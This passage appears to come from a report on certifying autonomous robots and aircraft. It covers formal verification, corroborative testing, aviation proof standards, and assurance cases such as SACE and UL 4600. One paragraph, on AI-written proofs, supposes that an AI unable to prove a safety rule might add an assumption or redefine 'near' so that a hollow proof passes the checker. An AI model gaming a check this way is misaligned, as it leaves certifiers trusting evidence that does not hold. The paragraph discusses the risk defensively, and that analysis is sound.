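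At least one of the white paper's principles seems too strict. It would keep people away from a robot until its developer has demonstrated that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance", including failures. Farrell and colleagues, again including Luckcuck, Fisher and Dennis, accept that nobody can guarantee absolute safety in an unpredictable environment. A developer who took the earlier wording literally could therefore never let people near a moving robot.

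One of the white paper's recommendations can be traced to a study by researchers including Fisher, Dixon and Eder, all organisers of the UK network. They studied a robot that hands table legs to a person, using formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each method to correct the others. The white paper cites the study and recommends the same "corroborative" approach. The research therefore reached a document that a regulator's staff helped to write, although Fisher co-wrote both the study and the white paper.

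The white paper is harder to trace after that. *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, 2022) presented it as a basis for "further consultation and discussion", so it is not official ONR guidance. Adelard's 2026 review for ONR describes earlier UK work on AI in the nuclear industry, including Adelard's own study for the regulator, a trial of AI safety cases and a joint paper with the US and Canadian regulators. The review does not mention the white paper in that description or list it among its 38 references.

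Adelard still reaches some similar conclusions. It recommends monitors that limit what an AI system can do, and it assumes that systems will stop learning before they enter service. The white paper had advised developers to avoid learning in service unless absolutely necessary. The idea could have come through ONR's staff, but experts could also have reached the same view independently, because a changing system is fairly obviously difficult to check.

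Mulvana and colleagues (2024) wrote a safety case for an AI-assisted glovebox, a sealed container for handling nuclear material, as a worked example for ONR's trial of new regulatory approaches. Fisher now advises government directly on robotics and autonomous systems, spending 40% of working time on secondment to a UK government department, according to Fisher's own page, *Michael Fisher*.

Standards groups could make the influence of research much easier to check. The IEEE 7009 group, for example, could add a column to its published literature list showing which requirement each source supports. Researchers could then see which of their results the committee had used.

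## Formal proof as evidence for certification

Many of the UK network's organisers work on formal verification and would like certifiers to accept proofs as evidence. A proof can cover every case of a mathematical description of a machine, which no amount of testing can do. But a certifier has to make a decision about the machine itself, which may not match the description.

### Checking a very simple robot

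A simplified delivery robot shows how the main methods work. The robot operates in steps of half a second. At each step it measures the distance to the nearest person and decides whether to move or stand still during the next step. It must never move while a person is within one metre:

G ¬(near ∧ moving)

As in the Safe-ROS formula, G means "always". The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so "near" and "moving" must never both be true.

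In the first design, the robot moves at the next step if nobody is within one metre now. A person is either near or not, and the robot is either moving or still, which gives four possible states. A model checker begins at the starting state, works out every state that could follow, and continues until it finds no new ones, checking the rule in each. Here it soon finds a violation:

1. The robot is still and nobody is near, so it decides to move.
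2. The robot is moving, but a person has just stepped within one metre.

A sequence that leads to a violation is called a counterexample. This one shows the developer that the robot is acting on a measurement that is one step old.

To repair the design, the developer lets the robot move only if the nearest person is more than two metres away, and assumes that the distance changes by at most one metre per step. There are now three distance ranges: near (within one metre), middle (one to two metres) and far (more than two metres).

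| State | Decision for the next step | States that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Far, still (start) | Move | Far, moving; middle, moving |
| Far, moving | Move | Far, moving; middle, moving |
| Middle, moving | Stand still | Far, still; middle, still; near, still |
| Middle, still | Stand still | Far, still; middle, still; near, still |
| Near, still | Stand still | Middle, still; near, still |

The sixth state, "near, moving", never appears in the last column, so the repaired design obeys the rule.

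A robot that never moved would also meet this requirement. The developer should therefore also check G (far → F moving), which requires that whenever the nearest person is far away, the robot eventually moves. The table shows that the robot then moves at the next step. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control system that prevents all conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They want regulators to specify how much traffic such a system has to handle.

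Theorem proving reaches the same result by logical argument, usually with software called a proof assistant that checks each step. Let d be the distance now and d′ the distance at the next step. If the robot moves at the next step, then d > 2. The distance falls by at most one metre, so d′ ≥ d − 1 > 1. The robot also starts still, so it never moves while a person is within one metre. This argument covers infinitely many distances, which the model checker could handle only by grouping them into three.

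Model checking is automatic and produces counterexamples, but each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Theorem proving can handle much larger systems, but Fisher and colleagues say that it requires the most experience of any method they review, and a failed proof gives no counterexample. They also describe program model checking, which searches the states of the actual program. It needs no separate model of the software but can be slow.

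### Three layers of decisions

No single method suits every decision a real system makes. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer responds quickly to sensor readings, as an autopilot does. The rules layer applies explicit rules to normal situations. The principles layer uses the kind of judgement pilots call airmanship to handle situations that the rules do not cover, or in which obeying them would do more harm than breaking them.

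When a drone is about to crash, its reactions layer keeps it as steady as possible, and its rules layer applies the rule against crossing a geofence, the virtual boundary of a forbidden area. But if that area is empty and the only alternative is to come down on a crowd, the principles layer should override the rule so that the drone crosses the boundary and warns air traffic control.

The last column of the table applies Fisher and colleagues' general requests to regulators to each layer.

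| Layer | What to verify | Methods | What a regulator would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | The controls keep the system stable and within physical limits | Simulation, testing, runtime monitors, and proofs about the equations of motion | Performance limits and the conditions in which they apply |
| Rules | Decisions comply with the written rules | Model checking, theorem proving, automatic analysis of the code, testing and runtime monitors | Rules precise enough to formalise, including ones that people take for granted |
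| Principles | The system breaks a rule only for an acceptable reason, and then chooses the least harmful option | Mainly model checking of the decision-making program | The circumstances that justify breaking a rule, and a ranking of bad outcomes |

A robot vacuum cleaner barely needs the third layer, the principles layer, because it can respond to almost anything unusual by switching itself off. For systems that do need this layer, Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it, which makes proof more important there.

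The regulator's column may be the hardest to fill, because existing rules assume a human reader. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with the licence a person needs for the same job. The regulator would examine what the licence tests, which human abilities it assumes, which laws apply and when people may justifiably depart from them, and how far the controls are designed for human hands and reaction times.

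Each of these may need a different test for software. A written exam works for student pilots because they cannot memorise every answer, so they have to understand the subject. Software could store all the answers without being able to apply any of them, so it should be tested in realistic scenarios instead. The abilities that licences take for granted are easier to overlook. No rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, since any pilot would notice if one came off. Fisher and colleagues mention a real flight on which an exploding engine set off many apparently unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Software would need an explicit way to connect such alerts to a single cause.

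### Why the reason for an action matters

Suppose two driverless cars break the speed limit. One has the wrong limit stored in its map, and the other has calculated that speeding up is the only way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues use this example to argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. The two cars' speed records could be identical, but the first car needs a corrected map, while the second may need no correction, depending on the law. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not allow drivers to speed even to save a life.

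An autonomous system can also act correctly for the wrong reason. If the car with the wrong map is stuck behind a lorry, it will obey the speed limit throughout a test and break it as soon as the road clears.

One way to expose reasons is to write the decision-making part as a rational agent. Such a program stores beliefs (statements about its surroundings), goals (what it should achieve) and intentions (what it has committed to doing). These terms do not imply that the program has a mind. Its plans specify which event triggers an action and which beliefs and goals must be present. A plan for the delivery robot might be "When the goal 'deliver to bay 4' appears, and the robot believes the curtain is open, enter the bay."

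A model checker can then examine the agent's reasons directly. For example, it could check that the robot never enters a bay unless it believes that the curtain is open or that a nurse has authorised it to enter. This is stronger evidence than a log to which a second program adds plausible reasons afterwards, because the agent uses the stored belief to make the decision.

As with the car that must stop for pedestrians, this does not show that the belief is true. A system that uses one neural network to turn images directly into wheel speeds has no explicit beliefs to check, so it needs techniques for verifying neural networks instead.

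### Evidence for an unmanned aircraft

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) is the most detailed attempt to check an agent against existing rules. An earlier study, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues), had checked a basic control system against a few of the UK's Rules of the Air. The 2014 study used an agent called the Executive, which flew a simulated aircraft from the airport ramp to its destination and requested information from seven subsystems, including the fuel sensor, the route planner and a sensor that detects other aircraft.

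The researchers wrote 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. They then used Agent JPF, a program model checker for agents, to check the Executive's own code.

One property required the Executive to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level. Agent JPF found a violation in under six minutes. The Executive received fuel readings at three points in the flight but deleted them at only two, so it could hold an old reading and a new one at the same time. It might then have approved a route for which it had too little fuel. The researchers added the missing deletion and ran the check again. The second check found no errors, though it took nearly two hours to search 365 states.

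Simulated flights had missed this fault because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. Simulating a flight that was short of fuel could have revealed it, but someone would have had to think of that scenario. Model checking did not require the scenario, although someone still had to think of the property to check.

The researchers in turn used simulation to correct the model checking. To check a rule about keeping 500 feet from other aircraft, they needed a model with positions and speeds. In it, another aircraft approached head-on, the Executive turned to avoid it, and the two passed 1,129 feet apart, compared with only 820 feet in a more realistic flight simulator. The model had let the aircraft change direction instantly, whereas the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding this turn rate reduced the separation in the model to 929 feet. The researchers then checked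 the rule for every sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and it held each time.

The remaining gap of 109 feet mattered little for a 500-foot rule, but it was in the dangerous direction because the corrected model gave a larger distance than the simulator. If the rule had required 900 feet, the aircraft would have obeyed it in the model and broken it in the simulator.

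*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) similarly warns that the abstract models used in model checking can lose details that a simulation keeps. However, Webster and colleagues point out that adding detail can make a check less general. A simple model can treat "another aircraft is approaching" as a condition that may be true or false at any time, so the model checker checks both cases. A detailed model covers only the encounters programmed into it. In this study, those were head-on encounters at constant altitude with an aircraft that took no avoiding action.

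The 23 properties also depend on the rest of the aircraft. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The corresponding property requires only that, if the Executive believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually believes that it has switched to "emergency avoid". The researchers assume that the planner will then calculate a right turn, that the flight controls will carry it out, and that the sensors are accurate. A certifier could accept this study as evidence about the Executive's decisions, but would need separate evidence that the aircraft turns right.

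### The robot and the table leg

The nuclear white paper's "corroborative" approach comes from Webster, Western and colleagues' *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016). They studied BERT 2, a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot holds out a table leg and uses sensors to check whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is taking its weight. It should let go only if all three are true. Otherwise, it should end the handover and keep hold of the leg.

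The researchers compared three methods:

- **Formal proof.** A model of about 300 lines, written for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, covered the robot, the person, the sensors and the passing of time. PRISM calculates how likely a property is to hold.
- **Simulation.** The robot's real code ran with a simulated person, while automatic checks looked for violations.
- **Physical trials.** People took table legs from the real robot in a laboratory.

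The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory. The researchers chose a success rate because it makes disagreements between methods easier to detect. With only a pass or fail result, two methods could appear to agree even if one predicts 96% success and the other 99%.

The results disagreed at first. A disagreement can come from an inaccurate model, a wrongly formalised requirement, or a bug in a tool. The researchers traced the discrepancies, corrected the models and requirements, and repeated the process until all three methods agreed.

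Physical trials were necessary because the formal model relied on untested assumptions about the sensors. The initial model assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time, because the researchers had no measurements or hardware specifications. If the three sensors' errors are independent, all three correctly recognise a ready person in about 86% of readings (0.95³), so a robot that took only one reading would miss the factory target. A second, independent reading would raise its success rate to about 98%. But if the gaze sensor fails because of the person's glasses, it will probably fail again on the second reading. PRISM can calculate the consequences of either assumption, but measurements are needed to determine which is right.

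Sensor accuracy also affects safety. One requirement is that the robot must not hand over the leg if the person is not ready. If someone is holding the leg properly but looking away, three sensors that are each 95% accurate would together wrongly indicate that the person is ready in about 4.5% of readings (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95). A proof about the robot's rule could still establish that it lets go only when all three sensors report that the person is ready. The certifier would have to decide whether the remaining risk of a dropped leg is acceptable.

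Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence if researchers have adjusted the models to achieve it, since a model tuned to match 50 physical trials should match those trials. A stronger test would be to hold back some trials, perhaps with people who have never met the robot, and see whether the finished model predicts the results. Such a test matters here because the study concerned a person familiar with the robot, and the formal model assumed that this person never became distracted.

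### The debris-removal gripper

A third study concerns the robot arm for grasping space debris, one of the ERAS workshop's case studies. Farrell and colleagues describe a spacecraft that uses a camera to find a good place to grasp a piece of debris, takes hold of it with an arm and gripper, and draws it closer without a collision. The system existed before verification began, so the engineers had to work out its requirements as well as check whether it met them.

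The engineers first modelled how the hardware and software fitted together, then wrote 20 requirements in FRET, the structured-English tool that the Safe-ROS team also used. The requirements covered the camera's three-dimensional data, the choice of grasping point, collisions, where the gripper touched the debris and how much force it applied. The engineers used Dafny to prove some properties before running the system, and runtime monitors to check its behaviour in simulation and on a physical rig.

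The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. But tests on the rig also showed that hardware limitations affected some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation. For example, a proof can establish that the software always chooses the best grasping point in the camera's data, and a simulated gripper can then close on exactly that point with exactly the right force. A real gripper may have some play in its joints and a motor that can apply force only in coarse steps, so it could miss the point even though the proof about choosing it is still correct.

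The rig also has limits, because a laboratory on Earth cannot fully reproduce a tumbling object in orbit. The most useful result for a certifier may be a list of the requirements on which simulation and hardware gave different results, since simulated evidence is weakest for those.

### How aviation lets proofs replace tests

Aviation already has rules for using proofs as evidence. The main software standard for civil aircraft is DO-178C, published by RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation. Fisher and colleagues describe compliance with it as the primary way to obtain approval for aircraft software. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows developers to use proofs for some checks that would otherwise require tests. The main conditions are:

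- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not.
- The developer must state and justify every assumption.
- The proof must cover each requirement fully, and the set of requirements must be complete.
- The developer must look for unintended flows of data and for code that no requirement calls for.
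- If the proof concerns the source code, the developer must show that the property survives translation into the code that the aircraft's computer runs.

Some tests on the aircraft's own type of computer are still necessary.

Developers who test aircraft software measure code coverage. If part of the code never runs during testing, they may have forgotten a requirement or left in code that serves no purpose. A proof about the stated requirements would not reveal either problem, so the conditions on completeness and surplus code require developers to look for both separately.

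The simple delivery robot could meet some of these conditions easily. Its formula is precise, and an established model checker could search its five reachable states. Justifying the assumption that the distance never changes by more than a metre in half a second would take more work, because somebody would have to measure how people move on the ward. The developer would also have to show that the program on the robot makes the same decisions as the model, which Safe-ROS did not do.

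DO-333 sets out how to prove that software meets its requirements, but not what those requirements should be when software in an autonomous aircraft takes over a pilot's judgement. Costello and Xu write in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* that there is no clear path for certifying a vehicle to make decisions now reserved for qualified pilots. They propose a preliminary approach for one such decision, choosing where to land.

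Cost has also limited the use of proof in established industries. Fisher and colleagues report that railway engineers formally verify only the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking.

### The argument from proof to certification

Somebody who wants certifiers to rely more on proofs might argue as follows:

1. The formal requirements express what the system should do.
2. The model matches the system.
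3. The verification tool is sound.
4. The environment behaves as the model assumes.
5. The tool has proved that the model meets the requirements.
6. The system will therefore do what it should, and a certifier should approve it.

If the first five statements are true, the system will do what it should. Certification is a legal assessment, so approval may also require, for example, a maintenance plan or trained operators. But most of the disagreement is about the first four statements.

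A requirement can change meaning when somebody formalises it, as the rule about turning right did, or it can be missing altogether, like the rule that an aircraft should have both wings. Fisher and colleagues call it hopeless to expect a clean, complete formal specification from running existing algorithms on existing standards.

Testing needs requirements too, and formalising them often exposes mistakes. Writing "near" as a formula, for example, forces the developer to decide whether it means one metre from the robot's centre or from its edge. But testing can also reveal problems that no requirement covers. A nurse who watches the robot in a corridor may notice that it blocks the fire exit whenever it stops. A model checker would not report this unless someone had written a requirement about fire exits.

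The proof about the simple robot relies on a model with a mistake of this kind. The model considers the distance only at the start of each step. Suppose a person is 1.1 metres away when a step begins and the robot is already moving. The person may cross the one-metre line almost immediately, but the robot keeps moving until the step ends, up to half a second later. The real robot then breaks the rule even though the proof is correct. Requiring three metres of clear space instead of two would solve this problem, because the distance can shrink by at most two metres between the measurement and the end of the step it controls. The developer would still have to allow for braking.

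There are two good answers to the objection that a proof about a model may not hold for the real system. The first is to check the real program, as Webster and colleagues did with the Executive, or to generate the program from the proved model. The second is to make the model deliberately pessimistic, so that it includes everything the real system can do and more. Anything that never happens in such a model never happens in reality. Both answers work well for decision rules but are weaker for brakes, grippers and wings, because engineers have to measure how these behave and the measurements may be wrong.

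A model checker is itself a complicated program and can give wrong results. A false alarm wastes time, but the developer can discover the mistake by following the counterexample. A false report of "no errors" is more dangerous because it usually gives the developer nothing to follow. Fisher and colleagues note that model checkers usually assert that a property holds without giving the full argument. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that Agent JPF would need a rigorous assessment, called tool qualification, before an aviation regulator could accept its results.

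The objection that verification tools may contain errors has the strongest reply. Proof assistants can record every step, so a second, much smaller program can check the whole proof. A developer can also run two independently written model checkers. Tests also depend on tools, such as simulators and measuring equipment, which are often harder to check than a proof.

The simple robot's proof assumes that the distance to a person changes by at most one metre per half-second step, or 2 metres per second. If the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and an adult walks towards it at 1.4, the distance shrinks at 1.9 metres per second and the assumption holds. If a child runs towards it at 3 metres per second, the distance shrinks by 1.75 metres in one step, which is more than the proof allows. If the robot is already moving and decides to keep going when the child is 2.5 metres away, the child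 could be only 0.75 metres away when the next step begins.

The usual reply is to state the assumption, restrict the robot to places where it holds, and monitor whether it still does. A monitor could stop the robot whenever anyone approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second, which would leave some margin. Fisher and colleagues mention research on detecting broken assumptions this way, but say its example was simpler than any real autonomous system. This approach also works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. If nobody considered glass doors, no monitor will check for them, though trials on the real ward might reveal the problem by accident.

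The four premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that a certifier can reasonably accept a proof in place of thousands of tests of the robot's decision rule, provided the rule runs as proved. Tests and measurements still have to show that the scanner detects people, that the brakes work and that people on the ward move as the developer assumed. For aircraft, Webster and colleagues similarly offer model checking and simulation as parts of a body of evidence.

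### What AI-written proofs change

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became able to write long mathematical proofs that a proof assistant can check. This reduces one of the main difficulties of theorem proving. Fisher and colleagues had written that setting up a proof is difficult even for trained experts and that companies can struggle to find qualified staff. A developer who could once prove only the braking logic may now be able to prove much more of the robot's software, and to repeat the proofs after each update.

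The certifier does not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the proof assistant checks every step. But the AI must not be able to alter what the proof assistant checks. An AI that cannot prove the rule about people within one metre might add an assumption, such as that nobody ever approaches, or change the definition of "near" to one centimetre. The proof assistant would then accept a proof that is valid but worthless as evidence. A developer can prevent this by fixing the definitions, assumptions and requirements before the AI starts, and rejecting any proof that changes them.

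AI helps less directly with the requirements. It can translate English into formulas quickly, but a plausible formula may be wrong. If the requirement is to stop immediately, an AI might write "F stopped", which is as weak as the Safe-ROS formula. One safeguard would be for several AI systems to formalise the same sentence separately, then to search for a situation in which their formulas give different results. If one formula allows the robot to turn on the spot beside a patient and another forbids it, the developer has found an ambiguity in the word "move" and can ask the hospital what it wants. This would not find unwritten requirements, though an AI might suggest some candidates.

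The model premise becomes easier to satisfy for software, since proofs that take less work make it more practical to verify the program itself. The debris gripper's problem would remain, because a proof cannot establish how much play a real joint has. The difficulty of satisfying the environment premise changes least. An AI can list assumptions the developer forgot, such as that no child will run towards the robot, but somebody still has to go to the ward and find out how fast children run there.

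Proofs that are easier to produce could also change how certifiers use their time. Suppose a developer submits 50,000 lines of AI-written proof about the delivery robot. A proof assistant can check those lines, so the certifier can concentrate on the few pages that the tool cannot assess, which contain the formulas, the model of the robot and the assumptions about people.

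## Joining evidence into an assurance case

A certifier who accepts the proof about the delivery robot's decision rule still has to consider scanner tests, braking trials and measurements of how people move on the ward. An assurance case sets out how these results fit together and why they are enough. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

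A developer complies with a prescriptive standard by carrying out the listed tasks or meeting the listed limits. This works well for products like those the committee had in mind. With an assurance case, the developer starts from a claim about one system in one setting and looks for whatever evidence would support it. A hospital robot, for example, needs evidence about confused patients that a warehouse robot does not. The developer has more freedom but must justify choices that a committee would otherwise have made.

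A record of the checks done under IEEE 1012 could serve as evidence in an assurance case. Safety standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles commonly require such a case, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026).

### A small case for the delivery robot

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from 1998. A GSN diagram has the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The table lists GSN's six elements, as Yan and colleagues describe them, and illustrates them with a case for the robot.

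| Element | What it records | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | On the ground-floor corridors, during its first year, the robot will strike a person less than once in 100,000 hours |
| Context | How to interpret a goal or strategy | A plan of the corridors and a definition of "strike" |
| Strategy | How a goal divides into smaller goals | Argue separately about detecting people, deciding to stop and braking |
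| Solution | Evidence for a goal | Scanner tests, a model-checking result and braking trials |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | Nobody runs in the corridors |
| Justification | Why a choice is acceptable | The robot can hit someone in its path only if detection, decision or braking fails |

The argument is that the robot will rarely strike anyone because it detects people in its path, always decides to stop for them and brakes in time. The scanner tests support the claim about detection, the model checking the claim about decisions, and the trials the claim about braking.

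Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. Suppose the robot meets somebody in its path ten times an hour, or a million times in 100,000 hours. To meet the main goal, it must fail in fewer than one in a million of these encounters. If the scanner detects the person in all 300 test approaches, the tests show only that it misses fewer than about one person in 100, with 95% confidence. The evidence falls short by a factor of 10,000, however good the proof about decisions is. The developer could add a bumper that cuts the motor, or make the robot slow and soft enough to hit someone harmlessly and claim a low rate of injuries instead.

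The structure also helps when something changes. If the hospital polishes its floors, the developer can start from the braking trials and work upwards to find every claim that needs new evidence.

### The York guidance

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous system. The University of York published this version, 1.1, in July 2026. The guidance has eight stages, divided into 31 activities. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in an argument pattern, a reusable GSN template. In the last column of the table, the examples for stages 1, 2, 3 and 6 come from SACE and the rest are illustrative.

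| Stage | Activities | What the developer does | Office delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | 1–4 | Define what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | People load the packages, and the description of the building includes what its doors are made of |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | 5–9 | Analyse the system's decisions and their outcomes | An object is in the robot's path and the robot keeps going |
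| 3. Safe operating concept | 10–12 | State how the whole system must behave | The moving robot sounds a warning when a person is present |
| 4. Safety requirements | 13–15 | Turn this into requirements for each part | The scanner reports a person within a tenth of a second |
| 5. Design | 16–18 | Justify the design | A separate computer can cut the motor |
| 6. Hazardous failures | 19–21 | Find and reduce dangers that the design introduces | The detector may miss translucent walls, so designers add a different type of sensor |
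| 7. Operation outside the context | 22–27 | Keep the system safe when it leaves its intended conditions | The robot rolls through an open fire door into the car park |
| 8. Verification | 28–31 | Show that the system meets its safety requirements | Engineers combine model checking, simulation and corridor trials |

The developer could notice the problem of glass doors at Stage 1 or Stage 6, but only if somebody thinks about what walls and doors are made of.

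In stage 2, the developer compares what is there with what the system believes is there. A robot can respond to a possible object by continuing, slowing down, changing its path or stopping. The object may be present or absent, and the robot may believe either, which gives 16 combinations for a single decision. Continuing is dangerous if the robot has missed an object, but even a robot that correctly stops may block a corridor. A false belief can also cause harm when nothing is there, as when a car stops at a roundabout for a nonexistent cyclist and is hit from behind.

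The top claim in SACE is that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody else has already defined "sufficiently safe". The SACE activities end before the system enters service, so a developer needs evidence from other sources about maintenance, monitoring and updates to support the whole claim.

SACE also relies on a companion document, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), for learned components. For example, a developer could use SACE to argue that stopping for people is the right requirement and to work out how reliably the camera software must detect them. The developer would then use AMLAS to argue that the trained software is reliable enough.

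### Arguing about operation outside the domain

SACE requires a separate argument for what happens when a system is outside its intended operating conditions (called the operational design domain for a road vehicle). A system may leave these conditions because they change suddenly, because it fails to notice the boundary, or because it notices but nobody is available to take over.

The system has to recognise the boundary with imperfect sensors. In one of SACE's examples, a car's rainfall limit is tied to the point at which its automatic wipers switch to fast. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. Similarly, a drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit, to allow for slow or noisy readings. The drone will then stay on the ground in some winds that it could handle.

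The developer then considers the system as it approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case the system might recognise the boundary too early or too late, make a mistake about whether it is there, or keep an old conclusion too briefly or for too long. For example, if the wind keeps varying around 12 km/h, the drone could switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside", so its designers might make it treat itself as outside for a minimum period.

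Handing control to a person can also be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 1.1 kilometres in that time. A ship that navigates itself only in wide channels could mistakenly keep control when the channel becomes too narrow, or mistakenly hand over in a wide channel when the crew is not ready. The safest response may be to return to the domain, perhaps by choosing a wider route.

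### Arguing about the verification itself

In stage 8 the developer must also justify the verification, because a test result does not show that the test was a good one. For each safety requirement checked by testing, the developer claims that the system passed, that there were enough tests, and that the people, tools and test platform make the results trustworthy. For a proof, the developer must justify the formal requirements, the model and the analysis, much as in the argument from proof to certification. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods "with caution" for autonomous systems and combining them with testing.

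Stage 8 contains most of the changes since version 1, which Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) published under the same title. In version 1, the verification log held both the planned checks and the reasons for them. Version 1.1 has a separate plan, and the log records who did what, when, and what went wrong. Version 1.1 also adds the claims about trustworthiness and requires the developer to explain how the different checks work together.

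The separate plan makes it harder to lower the target quietly. If the firm with the bridge drone planned 300 approaches and flew only 60, an assessor could see the difference by comparing the two documents. The firm might still be able to rewrite the plan afterwards, so the assessor should keep a dated copy.

Version 1 of SACE promised to validate the process on case studies "in the coming months" and add the details. Version 1.1 drops that promise but still describes fuller case studies as planned. SACE's many short examples explain the method well, but they are not evidence that developers who use it build safer systems.

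### UL 4600

In the United States, UL 4600 requires a safety case. The standards organisation UL (2020), formerly Underwriters Laboratories, published the first edition in April 2020. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

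The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence UL 4600 STANDARD FOR SAFETY Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2026) announced a committee meeting in April 2026 to discuss further proposed changes to UL 4600, including an annex with an example safety case.

UL 4600 addresses the quality of the safety argument and does not set a maximum stopping distance or a minimum number of test miles. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, a safety engineer quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), includes long lists of prompts for road vehicles, which remind developers of topics the case may need to cover.

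SACE and UL 4600 have different strengths. SACE offers templates for structuring an argument and applies to systems as varied as excavators and insulin pumps. It uses the word "shall", but it is voluntary guidance. UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles, and a developer can fail it by leaving out part of the required case. UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions mining and farm machines, light drones and cars. The standard also covers processes throughout a product's life, while SACE's activities end before the system enters service.

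A developer could build an argument from SACE's templates and then use UL 4600's prompts to look for omissions. Hawkins and colleagues recommend reading the two together, but they cite the superseded 2020 edition of UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) also treats UL 4600 as a complement to other standards, and argues that the established standards on faults and functional shortcomings are insufficient for highly automated vehicles.

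### Generating evidence from a robot's design

Assurance cases take time to write and become outdated when the design changes. Yan and colleagues have automated part of the work for robots whose software is modelled in RoboChart, a notation that describes software as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The notation is precise enough for model checkers and proof assistants to use.

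The process has four steps:

1. An engineer rewrites a requirement using a fixed template, such as "When A occurs, B shall also be seen".
2. A program turns the completed template into a formal property.
3. A model checker or proof assistant checks the property.
4. Another program attaches the result to the matching claim in the assurance case and removes any older result.

The main worked example is a robot that delivers mail between eight offices. Its battery starts with 20 units of charge, and each move uses one. The assurance case has to support the claim that the robot will deliver the mail, and one threat to this is a flat battery. The first software requirement is that the probability of running out of power at each office is below 0.5. The model checker PRISM searched 643,972 states for each office, in about 40 seconds per office, and found the requirement held for all eight.

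People still have to structure the requirements, which takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement and requires knowledge of the RoboChart model. If a check fails, an engineer must diagnose the problem with the underlying tools. Yan and colleagues also expect an engineer to review the case before a certifier sees it. They estimate that automation saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing each formal property and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the case. The first run may therefore save little time for someone who already knows the formal languages. The benefit is larger when the design changes and the same requirements must be rechecked.

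Automation also does not show that the requirements are strong enough. A mail robot certain to run out of power, but equally likely to do so at each office, would have a probability of only 0.125 per office and would easily meet the first requirement. The second requires the battery to last more than eight moves on average, but a robot with 20 units of power that uses one per move cannot run out in fewer than 20 moves. The third requires only that some possible sequence of events leaves the robot unstuck. A robot that nearly always ends up stranded could meet all three, so they only weakly support the claim about delivering mail.

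Templates can hide similar weaknesses. In another case study, a painting robot's controller must set the voltage to zero when the power supply fails. The template's wording is that the zero setting "shall also be seen", but the formal property only prevents other events from happening first. A controller that froze as soon as the power failed would satisfy the property without setting the voltage to zero. The templates spare engineers from learning the formal language, but an engineer who relies on them may not notice this mismatch.

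The remaining case studies cover an underwater vehicle's safety monitor and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. The four case studies together involve 12 formal properties, and their models have 5 to 25 states. Yan and colleagues accept that this is not industrial scale.

### Updating the argument when a result changes

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) aim to keep an assurance case up to date from design through operation and later modification. Their example is an imaginary robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A separate safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. The robot then waits to be retrieved.

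The team wrote PRISM2GSN, a program that runs whenever an engineer saves the PRISM properties file. It repeats the checks and rebuilds the GSN argument with one claim for each property, using the formula as context and the result as evidence. Engineers do not have to copy results by hand, which removes one source of mistakes.

An expert still has to write the models and properties. The team also checked the robot's logic in RoboChart, but someone has to link those results to the argument by hand. Someone also has to manually label the claims that depend on monitoring during operation. The monitors and the tools for deciding what to recheck after a modification are future work, so the study demonstrates only the design stage of continuous assurance.

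One of the properties seems weaker than its description. It is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower "Caution" mode. The formula is

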